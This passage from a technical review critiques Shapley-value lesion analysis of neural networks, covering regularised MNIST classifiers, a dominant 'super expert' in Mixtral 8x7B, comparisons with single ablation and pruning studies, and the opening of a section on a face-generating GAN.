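This makes it more likely that the mismatch is a general problem and not a quirk of a retrained 36-neuron network. But it doesn't test MSA, since Integrated Gradients takes much less compute and doesn't measure what a channel does when others are missing. The removals also tested groups of channels, so they don't show how well either measure ranks individual channels.

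Recorded activity is still useful, because a unit can carry information that an observer can decode even if the network doesn't use it. Fakhar and colleagues cite a study of macaque monkeys by Tremblay and colleagues, who found plenty of decodable information about the task in brain regions that weren't causally involved in it. A brain–machine interface only has to read an intended movement from recordings, so such a region could be a good place to put an electrode, though it would be a poor place to intervene to change the movement.

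## Hidden neurons in digit classifiers trained with and without regularisation

The way a network is trained can change how many of its units it depends on. For instance, dropout made the gender classifier somewhat less dependent on its top filters. Dropout is a form of regularisation, which means changing training so that a network is less likely to fit quirks of its training data. Dixit and colleagues studied another form, a penalty on large weights, in networks small enough to train many times.

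The networks classified MNIST digits and had one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained them with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, and repeated each experiment ten times. They lesioned hidden neurons by setting them to zero, then used MSA to measure each neuron's contribution to overall accuracy and to accuracy on each digit. Both penalties concentrated the contributions in a minority of neurons.

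### How the penalties work

Training adjusts the weights to minimise an error E. A penalty adds a cost for the weights themselves:

$$\text{L1: } E + \lambda\sum_k |w_k| \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } E + \lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, so weights that barely reduce the error end up at or very near zero. L2 pushes each weight in proportion to its size. It pushes a weight of 0.01 only a hundredth as hard as a weight of 1, so it shrinks large weights but rarely brings small ones to zero.

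The L2 result is a little surprising. The L2 penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 but only 0.5 in total for two weights of 0.5, so L2 would seem to favour spreading the computation across more neurons.

A possible explanation, which the preprint doesn't discuss, is that a hidden neuron's effect depends on its incoming and outgoing weights multiplied together. Take a neuron with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, both positive, and suppose it passes positive signals on unchanged. Its effect is then ab. The cheapest way to get a given effect is to make a and b equal, which gives these costs for a total effect of 1:

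| | One neuron | Two neurons with half the effect each |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost | 2 | 2.83 |
| L2 cost | 2 | 2 |

L1 favours putting the whole effect in one neuron, while L2 no longer favours spreading it out. The L2 penalty per unit of effect is the same for weak and strong neurons, so it can eliminate a neuron that hardly reduces the error. This would explain why both penalties concentrate the effect in fewer neurons and why L1 does so more strongly. The explanation assumes that the penalty covers both layers of weights.

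The preprint doesn't report the strength of the penalties in this experiment. A strong enough L1 penalty would leave any network with very few working neurons, so the size of the effect is specific to these settings.

### Removing the top 40 neurons or the other 160

Dixit and colleagues tested the rankings by removing neurons from the 200-neuron networks. When they removed the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values, the regularised networks' accuracy fell to chance level, an effect that was more pronounced with L1 than with L2. The unregularised network's accuracy was still about 50%. Removing the other 160 neurons instead did not reduce the regularised networks' accuracy and only slightly reduced the unregularised network's.

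The preprint concludes that unregularised networks are more robust to internal failure because they distribute their functions more widely. The removal results support this when the most important neurons are targeted, but most failures aren't targeted. If only 20 of a regularised network's 200 neurons contribute to its output, losing 40 at random would remove about four of those 20. The same loss in an unregularised network could remove 40 contributing neurons. The preprint doesn't report random removals, so it is unclear which network's performance would drop more.

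The comparison is also uneven. If a regularised network has no more than 40 working neurons, removing the top 40 removes all of them, and its accuracy has to fall to chance. Removing the same share of working neurons from each network would be fairer.

"Robust" can also mean able to lose the least important parts of a network, and the regularised networks did better by that standard. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for MNIST models whose training penalised their internal explanation values instead of their weights. Setting most of these values to a reference level, starting with the smallest, did not hurt performance, and models with an L1 penalty tolerated this best.

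### Would single ablation have found the same neurons?

Dixit and colleagues report no single-ablation baseline for these networks. Their removal results partly substitute for one, because the top 40 neurons and the other 160 make up the whole layer, so each group can be treated as one large unit.

Suppose the intact network has 95% accuracy, chance is 10%, and removing the 160 neurons does not reduce accuracy in either network. The last assumption slightly favours the unregularised network.

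| | Regularised | Unregularised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both groups lesioned | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy with only the top 40 intact | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy with only the other 160 intact | 10% | 50% |
| Accuracy with both groups intact | 95% | 95% |
| Loss from removing the top 40, in points | 85 | 45 |
| Loss from removing the other 160, in points | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the top 40 | 85 | 65 |
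| Shapley value of the other 160 | 0 | 20 |
| Interaction between the groups | 0 | −40 |

In the regularised network, removing one group at a time gives the same values as the Shapley calculation. In the unregularised network, the same method makes the 160 neurons look useless, although they can reach 50% accuracy by themselves and the Shapley value gives them 20 of the 85 points. The negative interaction means that the two groups partly duplicate each other, which explains at least part of the unregularised network's resilience.

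This calculation covers only two groups. Individual neurons within the top 40 may also compensate for each other, so single ablation could misestimate their contributions even in a regularised network. Checking this would have taken little compute, since single ablation needs only 201 runs per network. At msapy's usual 1,000 orderings, MSA in lazy mode needs 200,001 runs for one 200-neuron network, or about six million for all 30. The preprint doesn't give the number of orderings used here.

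Other work on Shapley values for pruning often leaves out the same comparison. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, argue for Shapley values with a tiny network that outputs the larger of two numbers. It has four hidden neurons:

- A and B are interchangeable, and each is active for half of the inputs.
- C is active for all inputs and matters more.
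- D has no effect, because its outgoing weight is zero.

They argue that a good measure should give D zero, treat A and B equally, give A, B and C some credit, and rank C above A and B. The Shapley value passes all four tests, while each of the four common pruning measures they examine fails at least one.

Single ablation, which isn't among those four measures, would also have passed. With both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10, removing A or B raises the mean squared error by 2.1, removing C raises it by 29.2, and removing D changes nothing. The Shapley values are 6.25 for A and B, 37.5 for C and 0 for D. Only the Shapley values add up to the full loss of 50, but both methods give the same ranking for pruning.

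*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) includes single ablation in its comparison, treating leave-one-out pruning as part of a more general framework based on Shapley values. It also proposes a benchmark, Oracle rank, for evaluating different rankings. A similar test on the MNIST networks would show whether the extra runs produced a better ranking.

### The index of distributed computation

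The removals compare only two groups of neurons. To describe the whole layer with one number, Dixit and colleagues introduce the index of distributed computation, D. They square each neuron's contribution, divide by the sum of the squares, and calculate the entropy of the resulting shares. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal and zero when one neuron has everything. Dividing it by its maximum, log N for N neurons, puts the index between 0 and 1:

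$$p_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2}, \qquad D = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

For a layer of four neurons with contributions of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the calculation goes like this:

1. The squares are 0.16, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.34.
2. The shares are about 0.47, 0.47, 0.03 and 0.03.
3. The entropy of these shares is about 0.92, using natural logarithms.
4. Dividing by log 4, or 1.39, gives an index of about 0.66.

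Without squaring, the index would be 0.86. Squaring gives a neuron with four times the contribution of another 16 times the weight, so the layer looks more concentrated. It also removes the sign, so a harmful neuron raises the index just as a helpful one would.

Squaring does make the index less sensitive to sampling error. Suppose 20 of 200 neurons share 85 percentage points equally. The other 180 contribute nothing, but their estimates are off by about 0.16 points. The true index is 0.57. With squaring, the noise raises it only to about 0.58. Using absolute values without squaring would raise it to about 0.74.

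The index fell as networks grew, and it fell further with L1 and L2 regularisation than without. Dixit and colleagues interpret the steeper fall as a sign that regularisation limits how much of a network is used. But the index also falls when a network gains idle neurons and nothing else changes. If 20 neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index is log 20/log N, which is 0.77 for 50 neurons and 0.57 for 200. Part of the reported fall may therefore come from dividing by log N.

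N raised to the power D is easier to compare across sizes, because it is the number of equal contributors that would produce the same index. It stays at 20 in this example. An index of 0.8 with 50 neurons corresponds to about 23 equal contributors and an index of 0.6 with 200 neurons to about 24, although the first looks much more distributed.

Comparing networks of the same size avoids this problem. The unregularised networks had a higher index than the regularised ones at every size, so the finding that penalties concentrate contributions doesn't depend on the normalisation. But a high index can have more than one cause. The index is 1 both for ten neurons that each add a tenth of the score and for ten neurons of which any one would be enough. The overlap between the top 40 and the other 160 suggests that backups account for some of the high index in the unregularised networks.

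### Hubs and negative contributions

Dixit and colleagues also mapped each neuron's contribution to each of the ten digits in 100-neuron networks. With L1 regularisation, a few neurons, which they call hubs, contributed substantially to several digits, and the others contributed very little. Regularisation therefore didn't produce a separate specialised neuron for each digit. This makes sense if each active neuron adds to the penalty, because a feature that helps with several digits is more useful for the same penalty.

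Without regularisation the contributions were more even, but some neurons contributed positively to certain digits and negatively to others. Dixit and colleagues describe this as a more suboptimal allocation of function. Some of it may be unavoidable, because a classifier has to choose one digit for each image. A neuron that makes "4" more likely will help with 4s but may make the network misclassify some 9s. As with the connection from −4 in the Space Invaders network, removing such a neuron might not improve the intact network, because another neuron may already correct those errors.

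The choice of score can also produce negative values, as with digit 8 in the msapy notebook. But this can happen with or without a penalty, so it doesn't explain why Dixit and colleagues single out the unregularised networks.

Negative values can identify harmful neurons in some networks. Ancona and colleagues took networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and random weights, and removed every neuron with a negative average contribution. The best result on MNIST was 50% accuracy, up from about 10%, without any training.

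For single inputs, however, they found that the same unit could have a large positive value for some examples and a large negative one for others. The average for such a unit can be near zero or negative even if the unit is essential for many of the images. For pruning, they therefore ranked units by the average plus twice the standard deviation across inputs, which protects units that matter a lot to some images. The digit maps of Dixit and colleagues show some of this variation, which their ranking by overall accuracy hides.

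### What the digits have in common

Dixit and colleagues use the index to compare how complex the digits are for a network. Digit 9 had the highest index and digit 1 the lowest. They attribute this to the complex curves of a 9 and the straight line of a 1. Both indices come from the same networks, so the number of neurons doesn't bias the comparison. The plotted values range from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which in a 200-neuron network would correspond to about 8 and 69 equal contributors.

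They interpret the index as the number of neurons that must cooperate to recognise a digit. That goes too far, because the index measures how evenly the credit is spread, and backup neurons share credit without being necessary. The shape of the digit may not be the only cause of the difference. A 9 looks like a 4, so the network needs to rule out the 4, while few digits look like a 1. Training a network on only 1s and 9s would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the shapes the same but remove the 4s.

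In networks with 50 hidden neurons, Dixit and colleagues correlated the neurons' contributions to one digit with their contributions to another. The correlations were high for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, which suggests that the network uses the same neurons to recognise the features these digits share. Neurons that distinguish a 4 from a 9 would lower the correlation, because they would help the network recognise one digit at the expense of the other.

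These correlations are harder to interpret in regularised networks, where idle neurons can make any two digits look similar. Suppose 40 of 50 neurons contribute nothing to either digit. The other ten contribute 8 points on average to each, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and their contributions to the two digits vary independently. The correlation would be about zero among those ten neurons but about 0.93 across all 50. Leaving out the idle neurons would show whether contributions to 4 and 9 are also correlated among the working ones.

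### Large weights and large contributions

People who prune networks often use large weights as an easily computed sign of importance. Dixit and colleagues tested this by correlating each neuron's Shapley value with the mean absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. Without regularisation, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, which they consider just enough for the task, and it rose in larger ones. With regularisation, especially L1, it was high at every network size.

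They suggest that every neuron matters in a barely sufficient network, so weight size is a poor indicator of which neurons matter more. In a larger network, some neurons become redundant while a dominant subset develops larger weights. The penalties strengthen this pattern by shrinking the redundant neurons' weights.

Idle neurons probably raise this correlation too. If most neurons in an L1 network have tiny weights and contribute nothing, weight size will correlate strongly with contribution even if it can't rank the neurons that do contribute. The high correlation would then show that small weights identify neurons that are safe to delete. That is useful in itself, because weight size might have identified most of the 160 dispensable neurons in these regularised networks with little computation and no lesion experiments.

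The measure of weight size may also lower the correlation in unregularised networks. Each hidden neuron has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, but only ten outgoing ones, so outgoing weights are just over 1% of the weights in a plain average over all 794. Setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero stops it from affecting the answer, but could leave its average almost as large as before. Neuron D in the example from Ancona and colleagues has the same problem.

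Some incoming weights have no effect because they come from pixels near the edge of the MNIST image, which are black in every training example. Training without a penalty leaves these weights at their random starting values, which add noise to the average, while a penalty shrinks them. A better test of whether weights predict contributions would multiply the size of the incoming weights by the size of the outgoing ones and leave out the edge pixels.

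In earlier pruning experiments on MNIST, reported in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018) started with 40 hidden neurons and removed them in stages, with two rounds of retraining after each stage. Ranking the neurons by Shapley value, by the size of their incoming weights or at random gave similar results until about 12 neurons were left. Below that, the Shapley ranking kept accuracy higher. Retraining may have hidden differences at earlier stages, because the remaining neurons could take over the functions of those removed.

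Ancona and colleagues pruned without retraining and measured the average rise in the network's loss as they removed units layer by layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, the loss rose by 0.11 with their version of the Shapley ranking, 0.19 with ranking by weight size and 0.29 with random removal. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 0.31, 0.47 and 0.48. Weight size was therefore a useful guide on Fashion-MNIST but hardly better than random removal on CIFAR-10.

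### How far one easy dataset generalises

Classifying MNIST digits takes very few hidden neurons, so a penalty can easily concentrate the computation in a small part of the layer. Stier and colleagues trained 100 networks of each size and found that seven hidden neurons were enough for an average accuracy of about 92%. A layer of 200 has nearly 30 times as many, so it isn't surprising that most of them can become idle. On a harder task, far fewer might be idle.

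Dixit and colleagues report more than 90% accuracy in every configuration, including their smallest networks, which have five hidden neurons. In the same results from Stier and colleagues, networks of that size averaged 88.8% after 50 passes through the data, and the best reached 90.6%. Different training could explain the gap, but five neurons are so close to the minimum needed for 90% accuracy that even a mild penalty might bring a network below it. Publishing the accuracy for each network size and penalty would show whether the smallest networks exceeded 90%.

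The ten repetitions make the result less dependent on any single training run, but they don't show whether hubs also form on other data or in deeper networks. Stier and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment on 20newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, where about nine neurons were enough to reach their accuracy threshold of 72%. This suggests that spare capacity isn't limited to networks trained on images of digits, but they didn't compare different penalties.

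In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has only one connection to each output. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, studied an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, where a first-layer neuron can affect an output through 16,384 paths. One such neuron was highly active for images of 3 but contributed little to the output for 3, because its positive and negative paths were individually strong but largely cancelled out. Their measure uses gradients instead of lesions, but the same cancellation could give a neuron a small Shapley value. A low value would then be weaker evidence that a neuron is idle in a deeper network than in the regularised networks of Dixit and colleagues.

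## Experts and layers in Mixtral 8x7B

The digit classifiers that Dixit and colleagues studied had at most 200 hidden neurons. To run MSA on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 46.7 billion parameters, they treated much larger pieces of the network as units. One of these units mattered far more than most of the others. Another group has since found what is apparently the same unit without computing any Shapley values, which raises the question of what nine days of MSA added.

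### Eight experts and a router

Mixtral reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has 32 layers, and each layer works in two stages. The first stage, attention, lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The second stage processes each token separately. Most language models use a single small network for this second stage, but Mixtral has eight in every layer, called experts, and a router that picks two of them for each token. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token after attention, the second stage turns it into

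$$x + \sum_{i \in \text{top 2}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. The x at the front is a skip connection, which carries the token past the experts unchanged.

The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer. Despite the name "expert", nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry during training.

This design saves computation but not memory. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues note in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) that Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters for any one token. All 46.7 billion still have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. Much of the interest in ranking experts comes from people who want to delete some of them.

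### Nine small tasks

Dixit and colleagues treated each of the 256 experts as a unit and drew 1,000 orderings. They scored the model on nine small tasks in three domains: arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They stored each weight in 4 bits so that the model would fit on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Janati and colleagues measured 24.2 gigabytes of memory for a 4-bit Mixtral. The 16-bit weights would need about 93 gigabytes, more than the larger version of the A100 has.

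Small tasks reduce the computation the analysis needs, but they make the values depend on a few questions. The preprint gives the number of countries in the capital-city task as 20 in its results and 30 in its methods. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, one country changes accuracy by 5 percentage points with 20 countries and 3.3 with 30. The Shapley values of the 256 experts add up to at most 100 percentage points, so the average is less than 0.4. Sampling more orderings would not reduce the dependence on a few questions, because every ordering uses the same countries.

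### One expert near the start

Dixit and colleagues found that removing one of the eight experts in a single layer lowered performance by 16%, but removing the other seven together caused little loss. They call this the first layer, but their numbering starts at zero, so it is probably layer 1, the second of the 32.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, started instead from the extremely large outputs of a few experts. They recorded the largest output of every expert while the model processed ordinary text. In the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, expert 3 in layer 1 reached 5,600, while the next highest expert reached 302. The same expert also stands out in the base version. They call such experts "super experts".

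They then removed the expert from the base model and compared the result with removing one random expert, averaged over five runs:

| Test | Intact | Super expert removed | Random expert removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 57.3% | 24.3% | 58.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.8% | 42.5% | 68.1% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 76.6% | 57.2% | 76.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.5% | 73.1% | 82.2% |

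Removing random experts from the same layer also did little harm, which fits the finding that the other seven experts are dispensable. This control is better than removing random experts from the whole model, because it separates the expert's effect from its layer's.

Su and colleagues conclude that super experts matter particularly for mathematical reasoning. For Mixtral, this partly reflects how they express the losses. They divide each drop by the intact model's score, which makes the drop look smaller on tests where guessing scores well. Guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, and almost nothing on GSM8K. Removing the expert eliminated 73% of the model's advantage over guessing on WinoGrande, 59% on MMLU and 58% on GSM8K, so the damage looks general.

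Their explanation for it involves attention. Each of a layer's attention heads divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see. When none of them is useful, the head needs somewhere harmless to put its attention, and in many language models this is the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Su and colleagues traced the process in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model with 6,144 experts, of which three are super experts:

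1. The router sends the first token to the super experts with exceptionally high weights.
2. These experts write huge values into the token's representation.
3. Skip connections carry the values through nearly all the later layers.
4. Attention heads in those layers use the values to recognise the token as a sink.

With the three experts removed, attention to the first token fell by about 90%, and the model began to repeat itself. Its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 88% to 1.4%.

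If Mixtral works the same way, its most valuable expert may store nothing about arithmetic or capital cities. It would mainly mark one token so that the rest of the network can function. The image classifiers had the same bottleneck problem, but here someone has looked inside a model and found a plausible mechanism.

### What the router does when an expert is missing

To lesion an expert, the experimenter has to silence its output, as with a neuron, and also decide whether the router can still select it.

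Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.6 and expert B 0.4, with C ranked third. Su and colleagues let the router choose as usual and skip A if it is chosen. The token then gets only B's output, still multiplied by 0.4. Janati and colleagues also remove A from the router, so the router picks B and C, and the token still gets two experts.

Skipping a missing expert is equivalent to setting a neuron to zero, as Dixit and colleagues did in their digit classifiers, and it has large effects once many experts are missing. In a coalition with half the experts intact, both of a token's chosen experts are missing about a quarter of the time. A token would therefore have no expert in about eight of the 32 layers, even though most of those layers still have working experts that the router could have used.

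With deletion, the remaining experts can stand in for the deleted ones, so experts with close substitutes should get lower values. Both lesions are valid. Deletion shows how a pruned model would perform, while skipping shows how much the network relies on the router's actual choices. The two could rank the experts differently, and running both on a few hundred coalitions would show whether they do.

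The choice also affects how to read the result for the seven dispensable experts. If lesioning means skipping them, most tokens lose some or all of the layer's processing with little effect on performance. If it means deleting them, every token goes to the one surviving expert, which may be enough on its own. Removing all eight would help, because a loss of about 16% would mean that the seven add little even when the important one is missing.

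### Removing experts before a maths test

Dixit and colleagues tested their ranking on GSM8K, where the intact model scored about 65%. The MSA used only the nine small tasks, so they were also testing whether the values carry over to harder problems.

| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked expert | slight gain |
| The 5 lowest-ranked | −4% |
| The 70 lowest-ranked | −14% |
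| The highest-ranked expert | about the same loss as the 70 lowest-ranked |
| The 40 highest-ranked | accuracy falls to zero |

The slight gain is weak evidence that the lowest-ranked expert was harmful. The preprint doesn't give the number of GSM8K questions used. With all 1,319 questions in the standard test set, a score of 65% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. With 200 questions, the standard error would be 3.4 points. Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but small changes would still be hard to distinguish from chance. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, removing random experts also raised the GSM8K score, by 0.8 points on average.

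A 4% loss is 4 points, or 2.6 points if relative to the baseline. A difference of that size would probably be real on the full test set, but it might not be on 200 questions. The 14% loss is much clearer, and the fall to zero can't be noise.

Removing the highest-ranked expert lowers the score by 9 to 14 points. If this is the super expert, the loss is smaller than expected, since Su and colleagues saw a loss of 33 points on the same benchmark. Their intact model also scored lower (57% rather than 65%), so the two experiments must have differed in the model version, the prompts or some other part of the set-up. It is also possible that the highest-ranked expert is not the super expert.

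### The missing random control

Dixit and colleagues report a loss of 14% after deleting 70 experts (27%), but unlike Ghorbani and Zou, they report no random removals. The result is therefore weak evidence for the ranking, because deleting 70 experts at random might cause a similar loss.

Janati and colleagues show why the comparison with random deletion matters. They rank Mixtral's experts by briefly training the router on example texts and measuring how much its weights for each expert change. They then discard the training and delete the experts whose weights changed least. Their main test is MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions on which the intact model scores 44.8%. Deleting the lowest-ranked expert from each of the 32 layers reduced the score to 40.2%, while deleting a random expert from each layer reduced it only to 41.9%. The ranking beat random choice only when more experts were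 deleted. With half the experts gone, the model scored 27.5% using the ranking and 16.3% using random choices.

Mixtral can therefore lose a fair number of arbitrary experts without much harm. A good ranking may already help when 70 experts are removed, but the GSM8K results can't show that.

The super expert complicates the random-deletion control. A random choice of 70 of the 256 experts includes it 27% of the time, and a random choice of four per layer includes it half the time. Since removing it lowers the MMLU score by 25 points, a ranking could beat random deletion at high pruning rates mainly by sparing this one expert. This might also explain part of the 11-point gap that Janati and colleagues found. A fairer control for the lowest 70 would delete many random sets of 70 experts, none of which includes the super expert.

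A similar change would make the top-40 result more informative. Removing the experts ranked 2 to 40 and keeping the first would show how much of the collapse comes from those 39. They must matter too, at least once the first is gone, because removing the first expert alone didn't bring accuracy to zero.

### Shared and specialised experts

An overall ranking can hide experts that serve only one kind of task. Dixit and colleagues say that MSA revealed language-specific experts in Mixtral. To see how much different tasks rely on the same experts, they correlated the experts' contributions across tasks, as they had done with neurons and digits. They did this separately for layers 0 to 5 and layers 6 to 31.

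*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* provides independent evidence that depth matters. It compares four models and finds that the experts within a layer are more diverse in deeper layers, except the last. More diverse experts can specialise more, though their differences could also be unrelated to the task.

The super expert could inflate the correlations for the early layers, much as idle neurons could for the digits. Layers 0 to 5 contain 48 experts. Suppose one of them contributes 16 points to each of two tasks, while the contributions of the other 47 vary around zero, independently for each task, with a standard deviation of half a point. The correlation between the tasks would be about 0.96, even though the contributions of those 47 experts are unrelated. So a high correlation in the early layers could mean that early experts do general work, or just that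 every task needs the same attention sink. Recalculating the correlation without the super expert, or using the experts' ranks instead of their values, would distinguish these explanations.

The study also compares the domains layer by layer. Adding up the values of a layer's eight experts shows how contributions vary with depth, but the sum isn't the same as the Shapley value of the whole layer. For example, suppose a network has two layers of two experts each, and it scores 1 if both experts in layer X and at least one in layer Y are present, and 0 otherwise.

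| | Layer X (both needed) | Layer Y (either suffices) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each expert | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Sum over the layer | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value of the layer as one unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The network fails if either layer X or layer Y is removed, so the two receive equal credit when each is treated as a single unit. Splitting them into experts makes Y appear one-fifth as important as X, because Y's experts can substitute for one another. A dip in expert contributions at one layer may therefore mean that the layer matters less or that its experts are more interchangeable.

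### Whole layers as units

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by lesioning whole layers of Mixtral and two Llama models. They counted the attention and expert stages as separate units, 64 in Mixtral, and lesioned a unit by passing the tokens around it through the skip connection. They also removed each unit on its own, so their study is one of the few to compare Shapley values for a language model with single ablation.

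In Mixtral, the three units with the highest Shapley values held 37.5% of the total, eight times their share of the units. They are the first attention stage and the first two expert stages. (One passage lists the fourth expert stage instead of the second, but the table of results lists the second.) Removing one of these three units lowered performance on six benchmarks by 23.5% on average, compared with 1.3% for removing one of the others. The second expert stage is layer 1 when counting from zero, so it contains the super expert.

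Su and colleagues' results suggest how much of that stage's importance comes from one expert. Their benchmarks included the same six, on which removing only the super expert lowered scores by an average of 15.6 points. The comparison is rough because the 23.5% is an average over three units and the two teams may have run the benchmarks differently.

Single ablation and Shapley values therefore picked out the same units in Mixtral. This agreement is unsurprising because the two calculations were so similar. Zhang and colleagues removed at most four units at once, and only adjacent ones. This cuts the number of configurations to about 250 but leaves out almost all the coalitions in the definition of the Shapley value. They acknowledge that leaving out the many small contributions in heavily damaged networks inflates the values, and that their sampling may introduce bias.

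The two methods disagree more about shares than about ranks. The single-ablation losses add up to about 70 points for the top three units and 79 for the other 61, which would give the top three 47% of the total rather than 37.5%. The combined loss of about 150 points, or 105 if the percentages are relative to the intact score, is also far larger than the gap between Mixtral's score and guessing. Mixtral averages about 70% on the six benchmarks in the tests by Su and colleagues, and guessing would average about 37.5%, a difference of only about 33 points.

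The two-unit network that needs both units shows the same pattern, so most layers probably depend on each other's output. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the less important layers may have overlapping functions. There may be some overlap, but if it dominated, the losses from removing one layer at a time would add up to less than the total.

In *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed 70% of the weights from several models, taking fewer from layers with high Shapley values. To estimate a layer's value, they lesioned only that layer and its nearest neighbours, which reduced the number of coalitions for a 32-layer model from 4.3 billion to 512. Their score was the inverse of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With SparseGPT, an existing pruning method, LLaMA-7B's perplexity was 18.4 when every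 layer lost the same share of its weights and 15.1 when the shares were based on the Shapley values. The intact model's perplexity was 5.7.

This shows that uneven pruning can beat even pruning, but not that Shapley values are needed to choose each layer's share. Ranking the layers by ablating them one at a time would need only 33 configurations. Some percentages in the paper's table are also wrong. For example, the table lists a fall in perplexity from 57.2 to 29.6 as an 18.01% improvement, but it is 48%.

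### Nine days on one A100

Dixit and colleagues' Mixtral analysis took just under nine days on one A100. With 1,000 orderings of 256 experts, there were up to 256,000 configurations to test, which works out to about three seconds each if the model ran every configuration once. If the run stopped each ordering when the model broke down, as Ghorbani and Zou's did, there were fewer configurations and each took longer.

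A model of this size can't generate much text in three seconds. Janati and colleagues measured 40.3 milliseconds per token for a 4-bit Mixtral on one A100, so it would produce about 75 tokens in that time if it answered one question at a time. That is enough for a few dozen answers of one or two tokens, and processing several questions together would allow more.

It also explains why the MSA couldn't use GSM8K directly. If a worked solution takes 150 tokens, the full test set needs about 2.2 hours at that speed, and 256,000 configurations would take about 65 years. Processing many questions at once would reduce this greatly, but probably not to nine days.

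Single ablation of all 256 experts needs 257 configurations, which would take about 13 minutes on the nine small tasks. Or the same nine days could be used to test each expert on roughly a thousand times as many questions, which would remove most of the noise from small samples. Single ablation would still miss experts that have backups. But it would have found the super expert, which evidently has no backup, since removing it alone does so much damage.

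*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts by their coalitions without lesioning any of them. It records which groups of experts the router picks together while the intact model processes sample questions, and treats the number of times the router picks a group as that group's value. An expert scores highly if the router often picks its groups and its partners appear in few other groups. The paper reports competitive accuracy on three newer models after deleting 20% or 40% of their experts, and states that the scores are not true Shapley values.

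The scores measure how much the model uses an expert, not how much the model's performance depends on that expert. The two could differ greatly for a super expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models in that study, the router strongly favours the super experts only for the first token and spreads the other tokens more evenly across experts. A count of the router's choices weights every token equally, so it could easily rank the model's most important experts as ordinary.

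## Filters and pixels in a face-generating network

In the Mixtral analysis, each run produced a score on a few questions. A network that draws faces has no obvious score, because there is no correct face to compare its output to, so Dixit and colleagues used the picture as the coalition value. They lesioned the face generator's filters in many combinations, calculated how much each filter contributed to every pixel, and used the results to group the filters by the features they affect, such as hair or teeth.

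### How the generator draws a face

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real photographs. After training, the generator produces a new face from each new list, without the discriminator.

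The generator turns a short list of numbers into thousands of pixels, so its layers enlarge their input, using transposed convolution. A layer multiplies each number in a small map by a patch of weights, places the resulting patch at the matching position on a larger map, and adds the values where patches overlap. Each filter produces one larger map.

The generator in this study has 1,987 filters and was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The preprint doesn't give the size of the generated pictures, but the number of filters is a clue. Six layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 128, 64 and 3 filters would add up to exactly 1,987. This layout resembles DCGAN, which Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their generator for bedroom scenes enlarges small maps in four steps into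 a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. A sixth layer would add another step, so the faces may be 128 by 128 pixels.

### A contribution for every pixel

Dixit and colleagues set lesioned filters to zero and generated 32 faces. Let V(S) be the whole array of faces that the generator produces when only the filters in S are intact. One element e of this array is the brightness of one colour at one pixel of one face. The Shapley Mode of filter i applies the usual formula to each element separately:

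$$\Phi_i[e] = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big(V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)[e] - V\big(S_i(R)\big)[e]\Big)$$

The calculation is the same as for the contributions over time in the echo state network, with pixels in place of moments.

DCGAN's outputs run from −1 for black to +1 for white. If this generator uses the same scale and outputs 0 when every filter is lesioned, V(∅) is a uniform grey image. In that case, the filters' contributions add up to the difference between the face and that grey image, and a negative contribution means that the filter darkens the pixel.

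Suppose a generator has two filters, A and B, and draws two pixels, one in the hair and one in the mouth:

| Intact filters | Hair pixel | Mouth pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 |

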